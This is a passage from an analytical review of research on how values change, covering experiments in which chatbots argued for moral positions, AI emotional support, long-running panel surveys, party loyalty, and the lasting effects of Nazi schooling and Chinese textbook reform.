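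The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. Strict arguments raised the average rating from 3.19 to 4.44, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. Lenient arguments lowered the average from 7.49 to 7.10, and it was 6.97 after two weeks. The average for events that people hadn't discussed stayed close to 5.4 throughout.

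Choosing the direction this way can make regression to the mean look like persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. The stable average of 5.4 doesn't rule this out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up can cancel out.

By a rough calculation, regression to the mean alone could account for all of the lasting lenient effect and a little under half of the strict one. If ratings of the same event two weeks apart correlate at 0.7 and the overall average is 5.4, people who started at 7.49 would be expected to give 5.4 + 0.7 × (7.49 − 5.4) = 6.86, a larger fall than the one that followed the lenient arguments. People who started at 3.19 would be expected to give 3.85, a rise of 0.66 points, compared with the observed 1.48.

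Teng and colleagues reply to this objection in their supplement. They split the undiscussed events into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below, and compared each group with the discussed events on which the chatbot had argued in the corresponding direction. Between the first rating and the second, five minutes later, only the ratings of discussed events changed. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, though the result for lenient arguments was only just significant (p = 0.045). People can also remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, so there would be little regression in that time.

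The reply is much less convincing about the following two weeks. High ratings of undiscussed events fell significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The difference between the two sets therefore shrank, although Teng and colleagues interpret the result as proof that the persuasion lasted. Testing whether any of the lenient effect survived would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both sets, but the supplement reports tests for only the two shorter intervals.

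Teng and colleagues' overall index of persuasion has a related problem. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for discussed events, so regression raises it, but it averages rises and falls for undiscussed events, and these largely cancel out. They also write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversations.

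Thinking about an event for five minutes could also make an extreme rating more moderate, whichever side the chatbot takes. Participants had no chance to do this for the other four events, because they were talking about pets. Tossing a coin to decide which way the chatbot argues would solve both this problem and regression, since the chatbot would then sometimes have to argue for raising a rating that was already high.

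It is also doubtful that the ratings measured values. To make people more lenient, the chatbot was instructed to bring up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure of the situation and whether the consequences could be undone. To make them stricter, it emphasized foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role. Many of these points concern what happened in the story. As with the story of the job applicant, someone who decides that the manager was under pressure from his boss may judge him less harshly and still care just as much about fairness.

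If people came to care more or less about fairness, one might expect their views on punishment to change too. Right after the conversation, the effect on how much punishment they recommended was small, and two weeks later the overall index showed no effect. Punishment ratings did rise after two weeks when the chatbot had argued for strictness, but they did not fall significantly when it had argued for leniency.

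Teng and colleagues add that participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them. They infer this because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which is less direct evidence than asking participants whether they had noticed the attempt.

### Arguing from rules or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by assigning the direction of persuasion at random. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot and judged it again. One version of the chatbot argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would have the best consequences. Two weeks after that, participants judged the same dilemmas alone.

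The researchers wanted to know what kind of reasoning lay behind the verdicts. In half of the dilemmas, called conflict dilemmas here, a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules and consequences support different answers. In the other, easier half, the act does too little good to justify the harm, so both support refusal. A person's consequences score is the share of acts they reject in the easier dilemmas minus the share they reject in the conflict dilemmas. Their rules score is the share they reject in the conflict dilemmas divided by one minus the consequences score. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts in the easier dilemmas and four of the ten in the conflict dilemmas would have a consequences score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a rules score of 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

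Each chatbot mainly raised the score for its own kind of reasoning. On a standardized scale, the average rules score of people who talked with the rules chatbot rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and had fallen to 0.37 two weeks later. The average consequences score of people who talked with the consequences chatbot rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and had fallen to 0.44 two weeks later. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, they differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

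This experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot. Such a group would have shown how much, if at all, people changed their answers simply because they had seen the dilemmas before. Practice cannot explain why the two chatbot groups came to differ, because both had the same amount, and each group's other score hardly changed. However, it remains uncertain how far each chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

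The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who talked with the rules chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules, and people who talked with the consequences chatbot scored 0.67 higher on consequences. The rules chatbot also lowered the consequences score by 0.75, which it had not clearly done in the first experiment.

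These are large effects, but the test included only dilemmas that the chatbot had just discussed. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit the influence of memory, and conclude that people had internalized the arguments. Yet dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others are memorable, and participants had argued about each one before giving a final verdict. Remembering even a few of those verdicts would be enough to change a score. If the person in the example had been persuaded to accept two more harmful acts in the conflict dilemmas, and later remembered only those two decisions, their consequences score would still be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 instead of 0.5.

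Participants in the second experiment also gave their opinions on 11 policies that the chatbots hadn't mentioned, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and restrictions on guns. This could have been a good test of transfer. Lyu and colleagues report that the rules chatbot, by raising people's rules scores, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. They had predicted this because they expected people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing to be reluctant to approve any new policy. The consequences chatbot had no such effect.

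The result depends on a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on the rules score by the relationship between that score and opposition to the policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation only of the first. The second is a correlation that could have other causes. Religious people, for example, may put more weight on moral rules and also oppose abortion, for reasons that a chatbot's arguments about other dilemmas would not affect. The product could then be large even if talking with the chatbot changed nobody's opinion of abortion. A more direct test would compare average support for each policy between people who talked with the rules chatbot and people who talked with no chatbot.

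### A chatbot with no position

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied chatbots that weren't trying to persuade anyone. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from an online forum. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. In another, a 23-year-old wanted to move out but was caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

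Participants wrote their first piece of advice alone. Before writing the second, most of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read a fixed, AI-written text about the same dilemma. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to make a recommendation or promote any values. Everyone then wrote the third piece of advice without AI. After each dilemma, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire, so they never rated the same description twice.

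The conversations moved people towards personal priorities, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) compared with the group that read the fixed text, and it was similar for all three chatbots. The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes.

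Most of the shift came from higher ratings for power and achievement. The original ratings for concern for others changed little, and their apparent fall came largely from subtracting each person's average score.

The effect of a neutral conversation was surprisingly large, comparable to those of exercises that promote a particular value. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the three systems share a Western emphasis on individual achievement, but they didn't test this explanation. People who talked with a chatbot also spent longer on the second dilemma, about 13 minutes compared with 9. Thinking longer about whether somebody should take a better job might bring ambition to mind even without a chatbot, so a comparison group should have spent the extra time thinking or writing alone.

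### Why the three results differ

| Study | Chatbot's task | Later questions | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Raise or lower moral ratings | The same eight events | +1.25 or −0.39 points out of 9 | +1.48 or −0.53 points after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Argue from rules or from consequences | The same 20 dilemmas | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
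| Rahman and colleagues | Help people think, without recommending anything | A new dilemma and new questionnaire items | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Close to zero by the next task |

The follow-up questions may explain much of the difference in results. Both studies that found lasting changes asked people again about cases they had already argued over, so participants could repeat the verdict they remembered. Similarly, someone who decided last month to give up beef can stick to the decision without reconsidering how much animals matter. Rahman's experiment used a new dilemma and new questions, so participants had to answer from the priorities they held at that moment.

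However, the studies also differ in other ways. Rahman's chatbots took no side, so participants had no conclusion to accept or defend afterwards. The conversation was also short, whereas people in Lyu's first experiment exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot. The half-hour exercises on benevolence showed that general value ratings can stay changed for longer than a few minutes, so the rapid return in Rahman's experiment may have more to do with neutral conversation than with values.

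A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Lyu's chatbots could discuss ten of the dilemmas with participants, and two weeks later the participants could judge all twenty. The effect would appear only for the discussed dilemmas if it came from memory alone, but for all twenty if participants had adopted a principle.

Even then, it would be hard to say whether the principle was a terminal value. A person who now refuses to sacrifice one individual for several others may have come to care about not using people as a means, whatever the benefits. Or they may have always wanted to do the right thing and changed their belief about what that is. It would help to ask people whether they think their earlier verdicts were mistakes about what is right or reflected priorities they no longer have, although many might not know.

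### Confiding in AI

Using an AI system can change people's taste for it as a confidant, even without any persuasion. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report several experiments on this, including one they ran with OpenAI in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects, or anything they liked.

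At the start and end of the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could select more than one answer. The share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. No group went without AI, so part of this change could reflect the spread of chatbots in general or the effect of taking part.

The random assignment of topics gives better evidence. Among people who had personal conversations, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points, from 31.6% to 43.2%. It rose by 9.5 points among those who could choose their own subjects and fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal ones. The difference between the personal and impersonal groups, 12.8 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations. Everyone used the chatbot every day, so familiarity alone doesn't explain this difference. People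 became more willing to confide in the chatbot mainly if they had the chance to. The results call for some caution because, of the 2,539 people who enrolled, those who talked to a chatbot every day for a month may have been unusually fond of it.

The change may have begun with a belief about how much emotional support AI can give. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to describe a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Talking with the AI also raised people's ratings of the emotional support AI can give by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. Participants who had originally wanted to talk to a human ended up rating AI's support about as highly as those who had wanted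 AI did at the start.

Those people had tried something and found it better than they expected. If that is the whole explanation, their taste for understanding and sympathy hasn't changed, and they have found another place to get it. A change of taste in the stricter sense would mean liking the conversations themselves more, even with the same beliefs about how supportive they are. A study could test for this by comparing how much people like the conversations when they hold the same opinion of AI's support but have had different amounts of practice with it.

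The chatbot's behavior may matter too. In the month-long experiment, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial preference and assigned topic. Each additional standard deviation of validation was associated with nearly double the odds of choosing AI. But the researchers did not assign validation at random, and people already growing attached to the chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate. If validation does cause the change, a company that profits from longer use has an incentive to make its chatbot validate users more.

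None of this shows that people want human company less for its own sake. The survey asked about venting and personal problems, and someone can prefer to complain to a chatbot while valuing their friends as much as ever. Still, among participants who had personal conversations, the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, even though they could have added AI to their answer without dropping anyone. These were stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues did not record whom participants later confided in. If people began confiding in their friends less, the friendships might weaken over several years, and what they want from other people might then change as well.

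## Surveys that follow the same people for years

Most of the experiments described so far ended within a few months. To follow people's values for longer, researchers use panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions every year or two. Changes in their answers can reflect anything that happened between surveys, including new jobs, children, elections and thousands of advertisements. Researchers don't assign these events at random, so they can see that somebody's values have changed but usually can't tell which event was responsible.

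### Average shifts and changes of place

Bardi and Goodwin distinguish a shift in a group's average from a change in people's positions within the group. In one study they describe, German adolescents came, on average, to value power and achievement more, and concern for others less, over a school year. A shift in the average can leave the order of the pupils unchanged, for example if every pupil's score rises by one point. If half the pupils in a class start to care more about achievement and the other half less, their order changes, but the average may stay the same.

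Researchers use rank-order stability to measure how much people change position relative to one another. It is the correlation between people's scores in an earlier survey and a later one, and it is 1 if everyone keeps their position and 0 if the earlier scores don't predict the later ones.

Measurement error makes stability look lower than it is. Suppose people differ in how much they value security, with a variance of 1, and these differences never change. Each answer also contains random error with a variance of 0.5, because people misread questions or answer in a hurry. The correlation between two surveys will then be 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, when without error it would be 1.

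Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, analysed seven surveys from 2008 to 2020 in which 1,599 Dutch people answered questions about Rokeach's values. The researchers grouped these into nine of Schwartz's values. The average correlation was 0.53 both between surveys one year apart and between the last two, which were three years apart. Over the full 12 years it was 0.44.

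If people's values drifted steadily, the three-year figure should be clearly lower than the one-year figure, but it isn't, so most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is probably error or passing mood. If the whole gap is, the true stability over 12 years is about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. A more cautious correction uses how well questions about the same value agree with one another, about 0.7 on average, and gives 0.44 / 0.7 = 0.63. On either estimate, people who cared unusually strongly about a value in 2008 mostly still did in 2020, but there was some lasting change. Only 24% of those who answered in 2008 completed all seven surveys, and people whose lives changed drastically may have been more likely to drop out.

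### New jobs, new countries and crises

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster et al., 2019) systematically reviews 19 publications on 25 samples of adults who answered Schwartz's questions at least twice. Rank-order stability was moderate to high, even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions. Average values changed a little, but seldom in the direction that theory or comparisons between age groups had predicted.

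The changes may be small partly because people choose situations that already suit their values. In 2014 Anat Bardi and colleagues published studies of new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values fitted their new surroundings early on. Values adapted most among the migrants, for whom more of daily life was new. So if a survey finds that police officers are unusually concerned with security, they may have been that way before their training.

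People don't choose a pandemic, so it is a better test of whether outside events change values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which adults' values changed during Covid-19. But this doesn't show that the change would outlast the danger. People may also rate safety as more important simply because they believe they have less of it.

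*The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four panel studies in which values rose and fell together much as Schwartz's circle predicts, so the changes that do occur are not just noise. The scoring can produce part of this pattern, but no experimenter was recommending a value, as one was in Maio's experiment.

### Values and personality

Lake and colleagues also compared how stable values and personality traits, such as sociability or anxiety, were in the same Australian panel. Over two years, the average correlation was 0.55 for 20 values and 0.75 for 15 traits. Part of this difference may come from the questionnaires. People picked the most and least important values from short lists, but rated how well descriptions of traits fit them.

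Values that matter a great deal to a person are also much more stable than values that matter little, a difference that the average doesn't show. Lake and colleagues estimated stability separately at different levels of importance. At the 80th percentile of importance, values were about as stable as traits (0.77 for values and 0.74 for traits). The desire for wealth had a stability of 0.92 at the 80th percentile and only 0.25 at the 20th.

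This would mean that people hold on to the values they care about most and change their minds about the rest. If so, an experiment that raises a value from a low position is weak evidence about whether anyone could talk a devout person out of their faith. However, the statistics may exaggerate the pattern. Most people give wealth a low score, so small errors can easily reorder the people near the bottom. Benevolence and security, the most popular values in the sample, did not clearly become more stable as they became more important. The exception for benevolence may help explain why half an hour of exercises could raise it even in students who presumably valued it already.

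### The impressionable years

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people form their lasting outlook in adolescence and early adulthood and change little afterwards. Governments that try to shape a generation through its schools rely on a similar idea. The Dutch panel gives it some support:

| Generation | Age in 2008 | People | Average correlation, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 16–28 | 106 | 0.34 |
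| Generation X | 29–43 | 343 | 0.43 |
| Baby boomers | 44–62 | 865 | 0.47 |
| Silent generation | 63 and over | 285 | 0.40 |

The youngest group, Millennials, also shifted most on average. The importance they gave to "an exciting life" fell by about 0.7 standard deviations in 12 years, according to a rough calculation from Leijen and colleagues' growth model. That is larger than the effect of the half-hour exercises on benevolence, though nobody set out to persuade them. The estimate is based on one questionnaire item and about a hundred people.

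Following the same people also keeps researchers from mistaking differences between generations for effects of aging, which is a common error. Older Dutch people cared less about pleasure and comfort than younger ones. This difference existed from the start, and no generation's interest in pleasure changed over the 12 years.

Other panels fit the hypothesis less well. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, studied German peace activists and a representative sample of Germans, and found that values kept developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before. Evans and Neundorf (2018), in *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, found that political values in England were about as stable among people aged 15 to 24 as among older people. They conclude that these values form even earlier, but they found that party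 loyalty became more stable with age.

### Settled dispositions

Someone who gives different answers in two surveys may have changed their mind for good, or may have drifted away from their usual view for a while. Two surveys can't separate these possibilities, but three can. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two simple models:

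- Settled dispositions: answer = the person's usual level + passing influences
- Active updating: answer = the person's previous answer + new influences

Suppose a woman rates the importance of obedience in children at 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If she has a settled disposition, both answers reflect it equally well, so the best guess for the third survey is their average, 3. If she has changed her mind, the best guess is 4, and her first answer no longer matters. Researchers can therefore test whether the second answer predicts the third better than the first does.

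Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions on opinions and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of them. For most of the others, the second answer predicted the third only slightly better than the first did.

When 2,259 people were asked whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third survey. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people as evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably nearer 37, because if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Even 37 people would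 be less than 2% of the sample.

A society's views can change a great deal even if individual adults hardly change theirs, because young people with different views replace the old. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey think most change in views on race, gender and family happens this way.

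All six questions about gay rights were exceptions, showing lasting change in a period when leading politicians were also changing their positions. New habits such as going to church also tended to last, perhaps because others in the congregation helped to keep them up. Age made a consistent difference on 22 questions. Most of these showed more updating among people under 30, but eight showed more among older people.

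The method cannot distinguish random errors in people's answers from temporary changes of mind, so these errors make dispositions seem more settled than they are. It would also miss a shift that moved everybody's views by the same amount, and four years may be too short. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) notes that longer panels have found changes in attitudes and values after major transitions. He uses six such panels to develop an account in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still adapt. In a later analysis of 609 questions from five countries, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, lasting change within people was common but generally small, which partly reconciles the two sides.

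These results help explain why the effects of so many experiments fade. If people tend to return to a usual level, a conversation or an essay can move them for an afternoon without changing that level. But most of the 183 questions concerned beliefs, attitudes and habits, so this tendency isn't unique to values. Kiley and Vaisey had no comparable data on tastes, such as taste in music. The closest evidence is the research on Americans who had moved house, some of whose brand preferences dated back 50 years.

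### What twin studies show

Some of the stability may come from genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores on a value correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, the simplest estimate is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, or 40%. This assumes that fraternal twins grow up in surroundings as similar as those of identical twins. Typical estimates for personality traits are around 40 to 50%, and Lake and colleagues report that values are heritable to a similar degree.

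A heritability of 40% describes differences between people in the conditions they live in. It doesn't mean that 40% of a person's values are beyond influence. If a campaign raised every twin's concern for the environment by one point, the correlations between twins and the heritability would stay the same, even though everyone had changed. Height is highly heritable, yet people in many countries grew much taller during the twentieth century as their food and health improved.

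### When party loyalty comes first

Psychologists often treat values as the foundation of attitudes, but several political scientists have found evidence that loyalty to a party or political camp can be more fundamental than values. The values they study are mostly "core political values", general principles such as equal opportunity or limited government.

Paul Goren's *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005) used a panel of Americans surveyed in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Party loyalty was more stable than any of the four values he measured. It also influenced later support for equal opportunity, limited government and moral tolerance, while none of the values influenced later party loyalty. James McCann reported in 1997 that Americans' core values shifted along partisan lines during a presidential campaign.

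Experiments have had similar results. In 2009 Goren and colleagues found that telling participants one of the parties supported a value changed how strongly participants endorsed it. Participants reacted more strongly to the party they opposed than to their own. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Political Values and Social Influence Drive Polarization*, Elizabeth Connors found that hearing politicians express values can lead people who pay close attention to how others see them to endorse those values.

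Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested moral foundations theory, which traces political disagreement to instinctive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In three panels from the United States and Australia, political attitudes were more stable than these concerns. Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape person's morals* reports that political ideology was two or three times better at predicting later moral concerns. Moral concerns didn't predict later ideology.

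Feelings about parties may affect people's political values more than they used to. Ollerenshaw (2023), in *Affective polarization and the destabilization of core political values*, analysed 2,670 Americans surveyed in 2016 and 2020. People who more strongly preferred their own party to the other one tended to move further from the other side's values, by 0.115 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difference in feeling. The effect of values on feelings was 0.094. For feelings about the presidential candidates, the effect on values was 0.156 and the reverse effect was 0.046. In a smaller panel from 1992 to 1996, earlier feelings did not clearly predict later values.

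All these panel results depend on testing whether earlier politics predicts later values among people with the same earlier values, and whether earlier values predict later politics among people with the same earlier politics. These tests can mislead. Suppose that people's moral values completely determine their politics and neither changes, but the moral questionnaire is unreliable. Some people who care a great deal about fairness will score too low in the first survey and higher in the second. Their politics already reflected how much they cared, so it will seem to have predicted a change in their values. Hatemi and colleagues report that faults in the questionnaire don't explain their findings, but Ollerenshaw warns that models of this kind usually show associations rather than causes.

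### The case for values as the deeper layer

Evans and Neundorf reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Goren. They followed 7,582 people in England between 1991 and 2007, using a statistical method that allows for errors in people's answers. Values were about twice as stable as party loyalty. People with left-wing values tended to move towards Labour and people with right-wing values towards the Conservatives, while party loyalty had almost no effect on later values. The pattern held for rich and poor, and for people with more and less education.

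The two countries may really differ, since American voters tend to follow their party more closely on policy. The method could also make values look more stable than they are. Evans and Neundorf sorted people into left, centre and right, with 58% in the centre, so someone could change considerably without moving to another group. And some of their six statements about values express beliefs, such as "Ordinary people get their fair share of the nation's wealth". People could give the same response to that statement for 16 years because their view of the economy stayed the same.

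Vishwanath (2025), in *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances*, analysed six American panels from 1992 to 2020. Egalitarian and traditionalist values were found to influence changes in people's policy attitudes at least as much as party or ideology did, including attitudes to policies that had only recently become controversial, such as those on transgender people.

Defenders can also distinguish political values from the personal values on Schwartz's circle, such as security or pleasure, which have no obvious connection to a party. Michele Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found no change in these personal values between surveys before and after an Italian national election. Another weakness of the experiments with party cues is that they record what people say they value. Someone who hears that the other party stands for equality may rate equality lower to show which side they are on, but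 still treat other people as equals.

Loyalties and professed political values probably influence each other, and the balance depends on the country, the period and the kind of value. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that these values are a fixed foundation for everything else. If loyalties can shape values, a persuader may achieve more by changing which group a person belongs to than by arguing about values directly.

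### Rare and determined persuasion

Panel studies show that adults' values seldom change much in ordinary life, but not whether someone determined to change them would fail. The people in these surveys mostly kept the same friends, families and sources of news, and the persuaders they met often disagreed with one another. A value can stay the same for 12 years because it is hard to change, or because nobody kept trying to change it.

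Large surveys are also poorly suited to finding rare cases. Suppose one person in a thousand joined a closed religious group and ended up with values unrelated to their earlier ones. The Dutch panel would include one or two of them, and the 12-year correlation would fall from 0.44 to about 0.4396. In practice it might not fall at all, because someone who has cut off contact with the outside world is unlikely to keep filling in online surveys.

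## Propaganda and state schooling

Governments have sometimes tried hard to change what people think and want. A state that controls the schools, the youth organizations and the radio can give millions of children the same message for years and silence anyone who disagrees. Economists and political scientists have measured the effects of some of these efforts, in one case half a century after the government responsible fell.

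### Natural experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up under a dictatorship. Comparing people who heard propaganda with people who didn't is misleading, because Nazi sympathizers, for example, were more likely to go to a Nazi rally. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which whether people got the message depended on something unrelated to their views, such as their year of birth or a hill between their town and a radio transmitter.

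Many of these studies compare changes rather than levels. Suppose a province gives new textbooks to pupils who start high school in 2008, and their trust in the police averages 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among pupils who started a year earlier. In a province that kept the old books, trust rose from 3.5 to 3.6 between the same two entry years. The estimated effect of the new books is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points. This allows for lasting differences between the provinces and for anything that affected pupils in both. It fails if something else happened in the first province that affected only the younger pupils.

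### Growing up under the Nazis

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, compared Germans born in different decades. Between 1933 and 1945, schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. Voigtländer and Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which 5,300 people of German descent answered seven questions about Jews on a seven-point scale. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if those respondents answered 6 or 7 to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

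People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, among whom the share was 3.6%. Their average answer to all seven questions was 0.35 points more antisemitic, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Part of this gap exists because Germans born later are generally less antisemitic. When Voigtländer and Voth compared the 1930s group only with other people born before 1950, the gap fell to 3.9 percentage points and 0.20 points on the scale. That is still a large difference 50 or 60 years later, among people who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended.

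People born in the 1920s also had more antisemitic views on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. As evidence, they show that in places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of that generation survived to take part in the surveys.

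Besides Nazi schooling, Germans born in the 1930s lived through bombing, hunger and defeat as children, and any of these could have embittered them. Differences between districts help to answer this objection. In Voigtländer and Voth's regression, being born in the 1930s raised the share of committed antisemites by about 4 percentage points in districts where antisemitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, and by about 8 points where they had won a tenth of the vote. It's hard to see why bombing and hunger would have followed this pattern.

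Children in the more antisemitic districts probably heard antisemitic views at home as well as at school. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, found evidence that parents passed antisemitism on to their children. Voth told the Associated Press that the propaganda worked especially well where children's surroundings were "already a bit anti-Semitic", according to The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic*.

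The role of schools is less certain. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s generation was, so Voigtländer and Voth attribute the effect mainly to schools and youth organizations. But these reached children everywhere in Germany, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Voigtländer and Voth also haven't ruled out the influence of parents, neighbours or the sight of Jews losing their rights and disappearing.

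The three questions that define a committed antisemite are all about factual beliefs. Someone who believes that Jews secretly control the world may oppose equal rights for them out of an ordinary wish for safety. Other questions in the survey, such as how respondents would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into their family, come closer to measuring hatred of a group. If people want a group gone whether or not it does any harm, that wish is a terminal value. The average of seven answers can't distinguish such a wish from false belief. However, the beliefs survived five decades in which German schools, courts and newspapers contradicted them, which suggests that something other than evidence sustained them.

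Researchers could also use the survey to test whether hostility to Jews extended to other groups, because it asked four of the seven questions about Turks and other foreigners too. If the 1930s generation were unusually hostile to all of these groups, the Nazis might have taught it a general contempt for outsiders. Unusual hostility to Jews alone would fit a narrower hatred, or a set of beliefs about Jews.

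### New textbooks in China

*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a much cleaner comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high-school politics textbooks province by province, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Students who entered high school just before the change used only the old books through all three years, and those who entered a year later used only the new ones. The university entrance exam changed to match, so students had good reason to learn the material.

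In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, most of whom had left high school one to four years earlier. About 94% correctly picked out the cover of the textbook they should have used. The researchers used government documents to identify the attitudes the reform was meant to change, then estimated its effect on each, as in the two-province example. A positive figure in the first nine rows means a change in the direction the government wanted.

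| Attitude or behaviour | Effect in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | Yes |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is uncommon | +0.16 | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | Yes |
| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | +0.16 | Borderline |
| Seeing participation as the mark of democracy | +0.10 | No |
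| Doubts about free markets | +0.19 | Yes |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 | No |
| Chinese rather than world identity | +0.07 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |
| Political activity | +0.08 | No |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | +0.21 | Yes |
| Having worked with minority students | +0.01 | No |

The effects were small to moderate, but several times larger than those of political advertisements, and they lasted for years. They were also specific, since trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organizations and people in general did not change.

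Most of the attitudes that moved rest on beliefs. A student who comes to think officials obey the law and seldom take bribes can trust them more without wanting anything new. The new books also contained more facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new ones were more likely to know that elections for village heads exist. The belief that China is democratic may partly reflect a change in what the word means, since the new books explained democracy as orderly participation under Communist Party leadership. Markets are a means to prosperity and stability, so doubts about them can also grow without any change in what a person ultimately wants.

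The targets that did not clearly change were those closest to values or group loyalty: attachment to the nation, solidarity between ethnic groups, and willingness to make sacrifices for the environment. Lack of effort may explain the failure on the environment, because the new books used the phrase "environmental protection" only four times. But it can't explain the result for identity, because mentions of the term for the Chinese nation as a single ethnic group rose from one to 100, and mentions of "homeland" rose from one to 51.

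The evidence for this contrast is limited. The margin of error for the effect on national identity runs from about −0.15 to +0.30 standard deviations, so that effect could be as large as the one on trust. Of the students, 93% said they would pay higher taxes or give up income to protect the environment, which left little room for an increase. The result for the index of environmental attitudes is fairly firm, though, because its margin of error excludes any gain above about 0.03 standard deviations. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw protecting the environment as a threat to economic growth, another of the government's priorities.

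The evidence on behaviour is limited. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their doubts about markets. They were not clearly more active in politics, but students in Beijing have few opportunities for political activity, and the youngest had never had the chance to vote.

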